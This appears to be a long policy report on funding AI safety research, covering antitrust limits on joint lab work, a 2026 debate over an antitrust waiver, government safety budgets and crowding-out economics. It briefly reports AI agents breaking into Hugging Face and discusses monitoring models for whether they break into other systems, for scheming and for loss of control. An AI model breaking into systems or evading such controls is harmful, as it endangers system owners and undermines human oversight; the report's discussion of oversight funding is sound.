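From 2000 until December 2024, companies could also consult Justice Department and FTC guidelines on collaborations between competitors. The agencies normally treated joint research as safe if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Few frontier labs could have relied on that, because there are so few of them, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse other collaborations.

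The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and do not appear to have issued a comparable replacement for AI safety work. In September 2026 the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, discussed possible new guidance, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. In the meantime the labs can use two older tools.

In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share very similar information about jailbreaks and break-in attempts, and some of it probably falls under the exemption already. The 2014 statement is less useful for assessing a joint research fund, and it doesn't help with an agreement on release dates.

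The other tool is a business review. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable reply reflects only the department's present intentions and does not bind private plaintiffs, though a judge may give it some weight. Felstead found no legal obstacle to the labs requesting a review, and suggested that they had not done so because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

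### The carmakers' research agreement

In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. American carmakers responded by working on the problem together through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents without charging each other. To the public, this looked like responsible cooperation on a danger that no company wanted to compete over.

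In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that the companies had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls, and had agreed to install new devices only on a common date. According to the complaint, they could have installed a device to control crankcase fumes on all their 1962 models nationwide, but agreed to wait until the 1963 models.

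The government alleged that the companies also agreed in early 1964 to tell California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which allowed it to require exhaust controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could equip those models with the controls.

The companies settled later that year without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the controls. It also required them to license the patents in the agreement to others for free.

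A pollution device made a car more expensive, and few buyers would pay extra for it. Once one company had a working device, regulators could require it from all of them, so the industry was better off if nobody succeeded too soon. A company competing alone might still have developed one to win a sales advantage, or to meet a rule its rivals could not. The patent agreement removed much of that incentive because every company would get the invention at the same time.

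AI labs could face a similar temptation. A reliable test for a dangerous ability might lead a government to block every model that fails it. If four labs jointly controlled all the research on such tests, they would share an interest in slow progress and doubtful results. This differs from ordinary free riding, where each lab has a reason to pay too little, because all the labs would have a reason to steer money away from the most useful work.

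In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three carmakers had held technical meetings on exhaust cleaning. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission told the companies that other parts of their cooperation, including joint work on software for the cleaning system, raised no concerns.

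Unlike the carmakers' 1969 arrangement, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project mostly pay outsiders. The AI Safety Fund also promised public results, and neither program is known to limit its donors' own research or to set a date for using the findings. A future fund that gave all its money to its members' own laboratories and kept the results private would look much more like the carmakers' arrangement.

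### Agreements to slow development

Some researchers want the labs to agree to the kind of delay that competition law makes risky. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Felstead examined, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all investigate, and resume work only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

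The legal risk depends on how the labs commit to this. The table follows Felstead's analysis of four versions.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The labs sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
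| A law or regulation requires the pause | None under antitrust law, because the labs are obeying the government |

A court might use the rule of reason because the auditor is independent, especially if the tests were objective and left nobody any discretion. But even with separate contracts, the court could still see that each lab accepted limits because its competitors did.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but the other company would presumably have to agree to the help. The two would then have an agreement under which one leaves the market. Felstead thought this might break Section 1, although the charter is too vague about when the promise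 applies for anyone to be sure.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasoned that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had shown what a swarm of badly aligned systems might do. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

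His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Holland & Knight wrote that the limits in the second step might involve checkpoints that a model must pass before further development, and caps on the computing power used for training or on the use of AI to improve AI.

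Amodei accepted that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express quoted him as writing that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call to slow down on the day the essay appeared, according to Holland & Knight. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane did not think his company needed a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

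The two companies may have disagreed less than it seemed. Lehane was referring to talks about safety, which are probably legal if the participants don't discuss prices or product plans. Amodei also wanted limits on how fast companies improve their models. By October, Koenig (2026) had reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond safety talks.

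Enforcers from both parties were skeptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that the regulation would keep new competitors out, while the exemption would let established companies stop competing. Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

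Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, thought existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, her counterpart at the Justice Department, argued that companies can build safe products without coordinating and that the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security. Woodward was the most encouraging of the four and offered to meet with any lab that had a specific concern.

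Smaller companies also objected. Aidan Gomez of Cohere described the proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape the rules for everyone else. Some lawmakers also suspected that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of anonymous antitrust experts. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them whether companies that slow or coordinate the release of new abilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would have welcomed agency guidance, such as prompt business reviews. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, citing *National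 Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. At least one was open to an exemption.

Very little of this argument was about paying for research. The Chamber asked about releases, Ferguson spoke about market power, and Amodei's proposal concerned the speed of development. None of the people quoted claimed competing labs need a waiver to give joint grants to universities, and Kanter's remark implies they do not. An enforcer can therefore reject a coordinated slowdown without questioning the legality of a pooled fund.

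Amodei changed his approach in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and limits on speed. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem because each lab would answer to the government instead of to its competitors. It would also give up the main advantage of a private agreement, that the labs could start without waiting for Congress.

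### The carve-out in the defence bill

Some members of Congress were working on an exemption before the essay appeared. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed adding one to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a similar amendment in the Senate on 13 July. Ten days later the sponsors also introduced it as a separate bill. They presented it mainly as a defence against foreign "distillation" (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers), according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

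The full text of the Senate amendment (Congressional Record, 2026) covers much more than distillation. It would protect two kinds of cooperation on serious risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control.

Companies could exchange information and "assistance" to study or reduce these risks. Assistance is defined to include software, hardware, data, staff and "other resources", which could well include money. A joint fund for biosecurity tests would therefore have a good claim to protection. Research that also improved the product would have a weaker claim, because any purpose besides security would have to be insubstantial. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, would probably fail that condition.

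Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, as long as they sent the attorney general written notice first. They would have to state the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not have to wait for permission. The government could not release the notice to the public, so customers might never learn why products were delayed.

Under the amendment, a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and only for security, and would need internal controls to keep what it received from being used for anything else. The attorney general could ask a judge to stop cooperation that was not in good faith. Companies could not use the exchange of information as cover for price fixing, market division or boycotts. That restriction refers only to the exchange of information and assistance, so a court might have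 to decide how far it applies to a joint delay.

The amendment's fate is unclear. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning it was available for later consideration but senators had not voted on it. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. In late November, Congress was still negotiating the bill and hoped to pass it by the end of 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The labs have no special protection until the bill becomes law with the exemption in it.

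### Has legal doubt stopped any research?

Felstead argued for reform even though he thought most joint testing, accident reporting and model building would probably survive a challenge. An investigation, he wrote, is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that wins. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against a project that a court would have allowed. In their 2000 guidelines, the agencies also acknowledged that a perception of hostility could deter useful collaborations.

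There is little direct evidence that fear of competition law has kept labs from working together on safety. Anthropic told the Commerce Department in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine whether and how labs could do so. This shows that the company was concerned, but it was also asking for something that would benefit it. Felstead concluded that labs are avoiding deeper cooperation out of fear, but did not identify a project that a lab had abandoned for that reason. Caution has probably caused some delay, since the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement took a year of work, part of which went into legal protections.

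Just Security made a stronger case for caution about joint action against distillation. If several labs agree to cut off the same suspicious customer, their agreement looks rather like a boycott, which can be illegal per se. A lawyer has good reason to hesitate over such an agreement, but a grant to a university doesn't raise the same problem.

Legal doubt did not stop the labs from cooperating after the withdrawal of the guidelines in December 2024. The Forum's information-sharing agreement, the cross-testing by Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies' contributions to the Alignment Project all came in the next 14 months. This is only rough evidence that legal doubt is not a major obstacle, because concern about AI was also growing in this period and the labs might have done even more under clearer rules.

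Better evidence would be records from the labs showing that lawyers had blocked a grant or that a donor had withdrawn on legal advice. OpenAI and Anthropic's abandoned plan for a second round of cross-testing might be such a case, but the reasons are not public. The labs could also remove much of the doubt by filing a notification under the 1993 law, which requires little more than a description of the project.

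Competition law is an especially poor explanation for why the AI Safety Fund is so small. Its donors have already accepted any legal risk of giving grants together, and an open research fund that is lawful at $10 million would very probably be lawful at $100 million.

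## How government research funding differs

A government that pays for safety research with taxes does not need to worry that the results will help a company's rivals. Economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that companies invest too little in research, partly because they can't capture all of its benefits. Most later arguments for public research funding build on their work.

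In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson argued that companies spend too little on basic research because they cannot capture enough of the benefit. The results often come years later, in a field where the company sells nothing. Nelson expected companies with many kinds of products to do more basic research, since they are more likely to have a use for whatever they discover. By this logic, Google, which also makes phones, maps and office software, has more reason than Anthropic to pay for speculative work.

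Kenneth Arrow gave three reasons for underfunding in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962):

- research is risky, and nobody will fully insure a company against failure, because an insured company would have little reason to succeed
- a discovery costs the same however many people use it, so it does the most good when it is free, which leaves the discoverer with no income from it
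- information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge it until they have seen it, and by then they have it.

Suppose a lab finds a better way to detect scheming and offers to sell it to a competitor. The competitor will want to know how the method works before paying, but once the lab has fully explained it, the competitor no longer needs to pay. The lab could keep the method secret, but then the competitor's models would stay more dangerous than necessary. Arrow concluded that a government or another body that does not need to make a profit has to fund some research.

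Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that research by American companies returned about 21% to the company that funded it and about 55% to society. They studied commercial research, and there is no comparable estimate for AI safety research.

Free riding has limits, though. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal pointed out in 1989 that a company needs its own researchers to understand and use other people's discoveries. Harold Demsetz raised a more basic objection in 1969, when he wrote that Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal alternative, which he called the "nirvana approach". Even if companies spend too little, a real government may not spend the right amount or choose the right projects.

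### A government and a company pool side by side

| | Government | Pool of competing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whose benefits count | The country's residents, including people who never use AI | The donors, and other people insofar as harm to them would hurt the donors |
| Where the money comes from | Taxes, which a free rider cannot refuse to pay | Voluntary payments |
| Time horizon | Potentially decades, though many budgets last a year | As long as the donors stay interested |
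| Access to models and expertise | Needs the companies' consent or a law, and pays staff less | The donors own the models and employ many of the experts |
| Publication | Often public, unless officials restrict it | Public if the donors agreed to that, but without their trade secrets |
| What makes the funder stop | An election, a budget cut or a new priority | A donor's departure, lower profits or fading public attention |

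A government counts benefits to more people than a lab does, but it mostly leaves out people in other countries. In the earlier example with four labs, the best total for research was $400 million a year, because the public gained 360·ln(G) from it and the labs gained 40·ln(G). Suppose three countries share the public's gain equally, at 120·ln(G) each, and all four labs are in one of them. That country's government counts a benefit of 160·ln(G), so it spends $160 million a year. Each of the other two would have spent only $120 million on its own, so they pay nothing and use the results. Governments can therefore free ride too, although $160 million is four times what the labs' own pool would have raised.

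UK AISI gets earlier access to models than researchers funded by the companies' AI Safety Fund. It tests the most powerful models before release, while the fund pays only for research on models already in use. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, but none found by its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department.

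Under an executive order of June 2026, AI developers in the United States can choose to give the government access to an unreleased model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A bill introduced by two members of Congress in November would make a review by the National Security Agency compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

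Governments have a harder time recruiting experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### What governments spend

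Government "AI safety" budgets pay for new research by outside researchers, as a pooled fund does, but also for an agency's staff, computing and tests of particular models. The table gives the main amounts, some of which cover several years.

| Programme | Amount | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 spending plan | £240 million | Testing, in-house research and running costs |
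| UK AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million | Testing and research |
| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Research grants |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Research by outside teams |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million, plus part of a loan | Testing, standards and running costs |
| Other AI work at CAISI's parent agency, fiscal 2026 | About $45 million | Research and measurement |

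#### Britain

The extra £120 million that the UK government announced just before its October 2026 budget is worth about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That is 16 times the AI Safety Fund. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that the money would support UK AISI's testing and research, but did not give the amount for each. The money adds to the £240 million in the government's 2025 plan, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, called UK AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

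Most of the £360 million probably won't reach outside researchers. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of AI systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund's total at £5 million, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. Even counting all of the £27 million Alignment Project, the two programmes add up to less than a tenth of the £360 million.

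The British research funder ARIA runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. Most of the teams are at universities. The programme aims to let groups of AI agents design and check software for critical systems, such as a power grid, with mathematical proof that the software is safe.

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the method. Researchers first create a precise language for describing the system, including any uncertainty about it, and for defining what counts as safe. An AI would then produce the control software and a "proof certificate", an argument that a computer can check quickly. People would need to trust that the description of the grid was accurate, but not the AI that wrote the software.

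This is the kind of research Nelson had in mind. One group of teams works mostly on mathematical theory and aims to produce a dissertation-length definition of these languages. ARIA lists some of the projects as closed, which may just mean they have finished.

UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion over four years to AI in general, not only AI safety, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

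#### The United States

FedScoop reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. It also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so it can spend about $15 million this year. Transformer wrote in the summer, before the October increase, that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

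CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also has other AI researchers. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including CAISI's $10 million, according to a letter from lawmakers, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Not all of the other $45 million is for safety.

Three proposals would give CAISI more:

- The White House asked for $28 million for fiscal 2027, up from a base that NIST puts at $11 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*.
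- H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would make CAISI permanent and authorise $20 million a year.
- An earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The $100 million is the furthest from becoming actual funding. Obernolte and Trahan published the draft on 4 June and then split it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee advanced the CAISI bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer gave another reason for the lower figure, a House rule that capped the increase at $20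 million.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats then take control of both chambers, following the elections described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if the bill passes, it only authorises the money, and CAISI will get none of it until Congress also includes it in a spending law.

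The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, is closer to a grant fund. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a machine learning safety programme supported by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. That is about the size of the entire AI Safety Fund.

#### The European Union

The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI, mainly through its research programme Horizon Europe and its technology programme Digital Europe. Most of this is for developing and using AI, so the total is not comparable to a safety fund. A narrower example is the €9 million contract competition that the Commission's AI Office opened in 2025 for outside help in assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and in enforcing the EU's AI law. Like much of UK AISI's budget, this money pays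 for tests and advice more than open-ended research.

### How politics can distort public research

Public research funding depends on the political calendar. The American fiscal year starts in October, but Congress did not finish the fiscal 2026 budget until the end of January 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. An agency that spends the first four months of the year without knowing its budget will hesitate to hire or to promise a three-year grant.

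Government funding for one subject can also rise while the budget of the agency that houses it falls. For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed more than doubling CAISI's budget, but also cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million and reducing the NSF's funding. Congress largely rejected similar cuts the year before and may do so again, but researchers have to plan without knowing. According to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kratsios told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027.

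A new government can also change what counts as safety. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Obernolte, a Republican, said the institute had kept many of its functions and that it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency.

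Britain had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name four months earlier, without a change of government. The new focus included weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The minister insisted that the institute's work would stay the same, but researchers who study AI bias would still have reason to seek funding elsewhere.

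Political disputes can affect individual government staff. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI after four days. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. A pooled fund has its own conflicts of interest, but its donors would find it hard to dismiss someone for having worked at one of the donor labs.

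Publication is supposed to be a strength of public research, but in June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models. In August, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies met officials at the White House, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was keeping its rules for frontier models private. Officials sometimes have good reason for secrecy, since a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could teach somebody how to make one. But when a government withholds its results, taxpayers fund research that most of the public cannot use. The AI Safety Fund, which promised to make its results public, has the better policy on this point.

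Competition between countries can distort research much as competition between labs can. According to Gates and Szakal, the extra money for CAISI was meant to promote American AI and its "dominance over foreign competitors". It would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks and for analysis of Chinese models. Some of that analysis is useful for safety, because people everywhere can download Chinese open-weight models. But a government that wants its companies to win may still be slow to publish a method that would help foreign labs, or a finding that would embarrass its own. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill to let American labs and universities work with Chinese counterparts on safety tests.

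Lobbying affects how much a government spends and where. Of NIST's $1.85 billion budget for fiscal 2026, about $663 million went to projects that individual members of Congress had requested, often buildings or equipment for institutions in their own districts. That is 66 times CAISI's budget. The sponsors did not have to show that these projects were more useful than other research, though many of the projects may be worthwhile.

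AI companies also have connections in government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic, and praised the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab when it was announced, as Reid reported. This isn't evidence of impropriety, but companies would benefit if governments paid for research that the companies would otherwise do themselves, and they employ people who know which officials to ask.

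### Does public money replace company money?

Public spending can cause private spending on the same thing to fall, which economists call crowding out. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed that if the government taxes each donor by no more than the donor was already giving, and spends the money on the same good, donors cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax, so total spending does not change.

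Suppose two labs each have $90 million to divide between shared safety research and everything else. Each lab maximizes ln(x) + ln(G), where x is the money it keeps and G is the total spent on the research, both in millions of dollars. A lab that gives anything gives until x = G. Without government funding, each lab gives $30 million and keeps $60 million, and total research spending is also $60 million.

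| What the government does | Each lab gives | Total research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 million | $60 million |
| Taxes each lab $10 million and spends it on research | $20 million | $60 million |
| Taxes each lab $40 million and spends it on research | Nothing | $80 million |
| Spends $20 million from other taxpayers | $23.3 million | $66.7 million |
| Spends $150 million from other taxpayers | Nothing | $150 million |

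In the second row, the labs treat the tax as part of their gift. In the third, the tax is larger than the gift, so they cannot offset all of it. In the last two rows, other people pay and the total rises, but the labs still give less. The $20 million from other taxpayers adds only $6.7 million to the total.

Labs cannot cut more than they were giving, so crowding out matters most when a public programme is small compared with the private money. Known company contributions to existing shared funds total roughly $14 million. If the British government's extra $161 million displaced all of that, most of the increase would remain. Crowding out would be more serious if labs cut their in-house safety research, on which they probably spend much more.

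Bergstrom, Blume and Varian assumed that donors care only about the total amount given. Real donors also enjoy giving or like to be seen giving, and they get neither benefit from paying a tax. A company that pays for safety research partly for its reputation will keep funding some of it after the government starts funding it too.

#### Evidence from charities and companies

James Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value. Most of the drop occurred because the charities spent less on fundraising once they had the grant. If a pooled fund gets government money, its managers may likewise stop asking the labs for more.

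The evidence on company research is more encouraging but mixed. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of studies in 2000, and about a third found that public money replaced private money. Results differ even between studies of the same American programme of grants to small companies. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that the grants displaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Sabrina Howell (2017) compared energy companies that had just won a grant with ones that had just missed it, and found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of getting venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. These findings could both be right, because Wallsten measured companies' own spending while Howell measured funding from investors.

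Crowding out is difficult to measure because governments do not choose industries at random. If they support industries that are already growing, public and private spending will rise together even if the support has no effect. If they rescue struggling industries, the support will look harmful.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, a 2019 working paper, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tried to avoid this problem. Defence budgets change mostly for military and political reasons, such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of 11 September 2001. An increase in a country's defence research affects some industries, such as aerospace, much more than others. The economists used these national changes to predict how much extra public money each industry would receive, then checked whether its private research spending also changed. They used data on 26 industries in 23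 countries from 1987 to 2009, and separate data on French companies.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?", a 2019 working paper, found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 4.3% increase in privately funded research. A later version put the figure at 5% to 6%. Public money attracted private money instead of replacing it. Companies also hired more researchers, so the extra spending did not just raise salaries. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

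The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and industry were already spending. If each spends $50 million, a 10% increase in public funding is $5 million, and a 4.3% rise in private spending is $2.15 million, or 43 cents per public dollar. If the government spends $10 million and industry spends $90 million, the same 10% increase is $1 million and would bring in almost $3.9 million of private money. Applying these percentages to AI safety would be unwise because total private spending there is unknown.

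Defence research also differs because much of the money goes to companies, which build laboratories and learn skills they can later use in products for sale. A university grant for alignment theory gives an AI lab much less reason to spend more of its own money. Public money would be more likely to attract private spending if it paid for things that make a lab's research more productive, such as shared test equipment, or trained more safety researchers. Otherwise a larger public budget may mostly lead governments and labs to bid for the same few experts.

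OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project after the British government started it. The government's leadership may have attracted their money, but without it they might have given the money to someone else.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

Governments can also get companies to spend more on safety without public money. One attempt is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft helped to found the AI Safety Fund.

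Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed four layers of protection that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
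- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

None of these commits anyone to fund research. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. The quoted parts include a promise to meet and establish standards and best practices, but no research budget, shared fund or amount of money. The companies will have to pay auditors and staff, and some of that work may produce better tests. But an auditor mainly applies existing methods to one company's models and reports to that company's board, so rivals can learn from the work only if the company publishes the results.

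Even a small research pledge could have made a difference. If each of the six companies had promised $10 million a year, the total of $60 million a year would have exceeded the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the Cooperative AI call combined.

The accord is also voluntary. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also planned to consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord.

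On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines for each company to form its internal team and hire an auditor (31 December 2026) and to have minimum standards for its controls (31 January 2027). Its board committee should also aim to meet by the January deadline to review compliance. The terms CNA (2026) reported from the White House's statement again included no money for research.

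## Who paid for safety research in nuclear power, aviation and cars

Nuclear operators, airlines and carmakers had to settle who would pay for safety research long before AI labs did, and software companies did so hurriedly in 2014. The money came from taxes, company dues or insurers, depending on the industry, and usually after an accident.

### Government tests of reactor accidents

By the late 1960s American utilities were ordering much larger reactors than before. The main fear was that a big cooling pipe would break and the fuel would melt before emergency water reached it. Nobody had seen such an accident, so engineers relied on computer models they could not check. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency in charge of nuclear power, paid for two projects to study this kind of accident.

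The US Atomic Energy Commission commissioned the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen's team listed the failures that could start an accident and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. For example, if a pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a given year and the emergency cooling has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000 a year, provided the two failures are independent. The team added up many such chains and put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the big pipe breaks that had worried regulators most.

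The study came out in October 1975. By then Congress had abolished the AEC, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and had given its regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A review panel in 1978 praised the study's method but thought the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

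Two months later a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water leaked out, and the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned about small leaks and human error more than three years earlier, but regulators and utilities had done little about either.

The other project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small working reactor in Idaho that the government built so researchers could drain its coolant. After long delays, they ran the first such test with nuclear heat in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted. After Three Mile Island, they turned to tests of small leaks. In the last test, in 1985, they let part of the core overheat until the fuel broke apart. By then a group of countries was sharing the cost.

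No utility would have built LOFT alone, because it produced no electricity to sell and every plant owner in the world could use the results. But utilities did benefit. In 1988 the NRC, relying on LOFT and other research, let them replace deliberately pessimistic safety calculations with more realistic ones, and some plants could then run at higher power. No one can say how many accidents the tests prevented, if any.

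### The utilities' research pool

The electric utilities also set up their own research pool, to avoid a tax. In the early 1970s Congress was considering a federal agency for electricity research, funded by a tax on electricity bills. According to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, the industry offered to run a non-profit institute instead, and Congress accepted. This became the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which worked on reactor safety as well as other subjects ranging from power lines to pollution.

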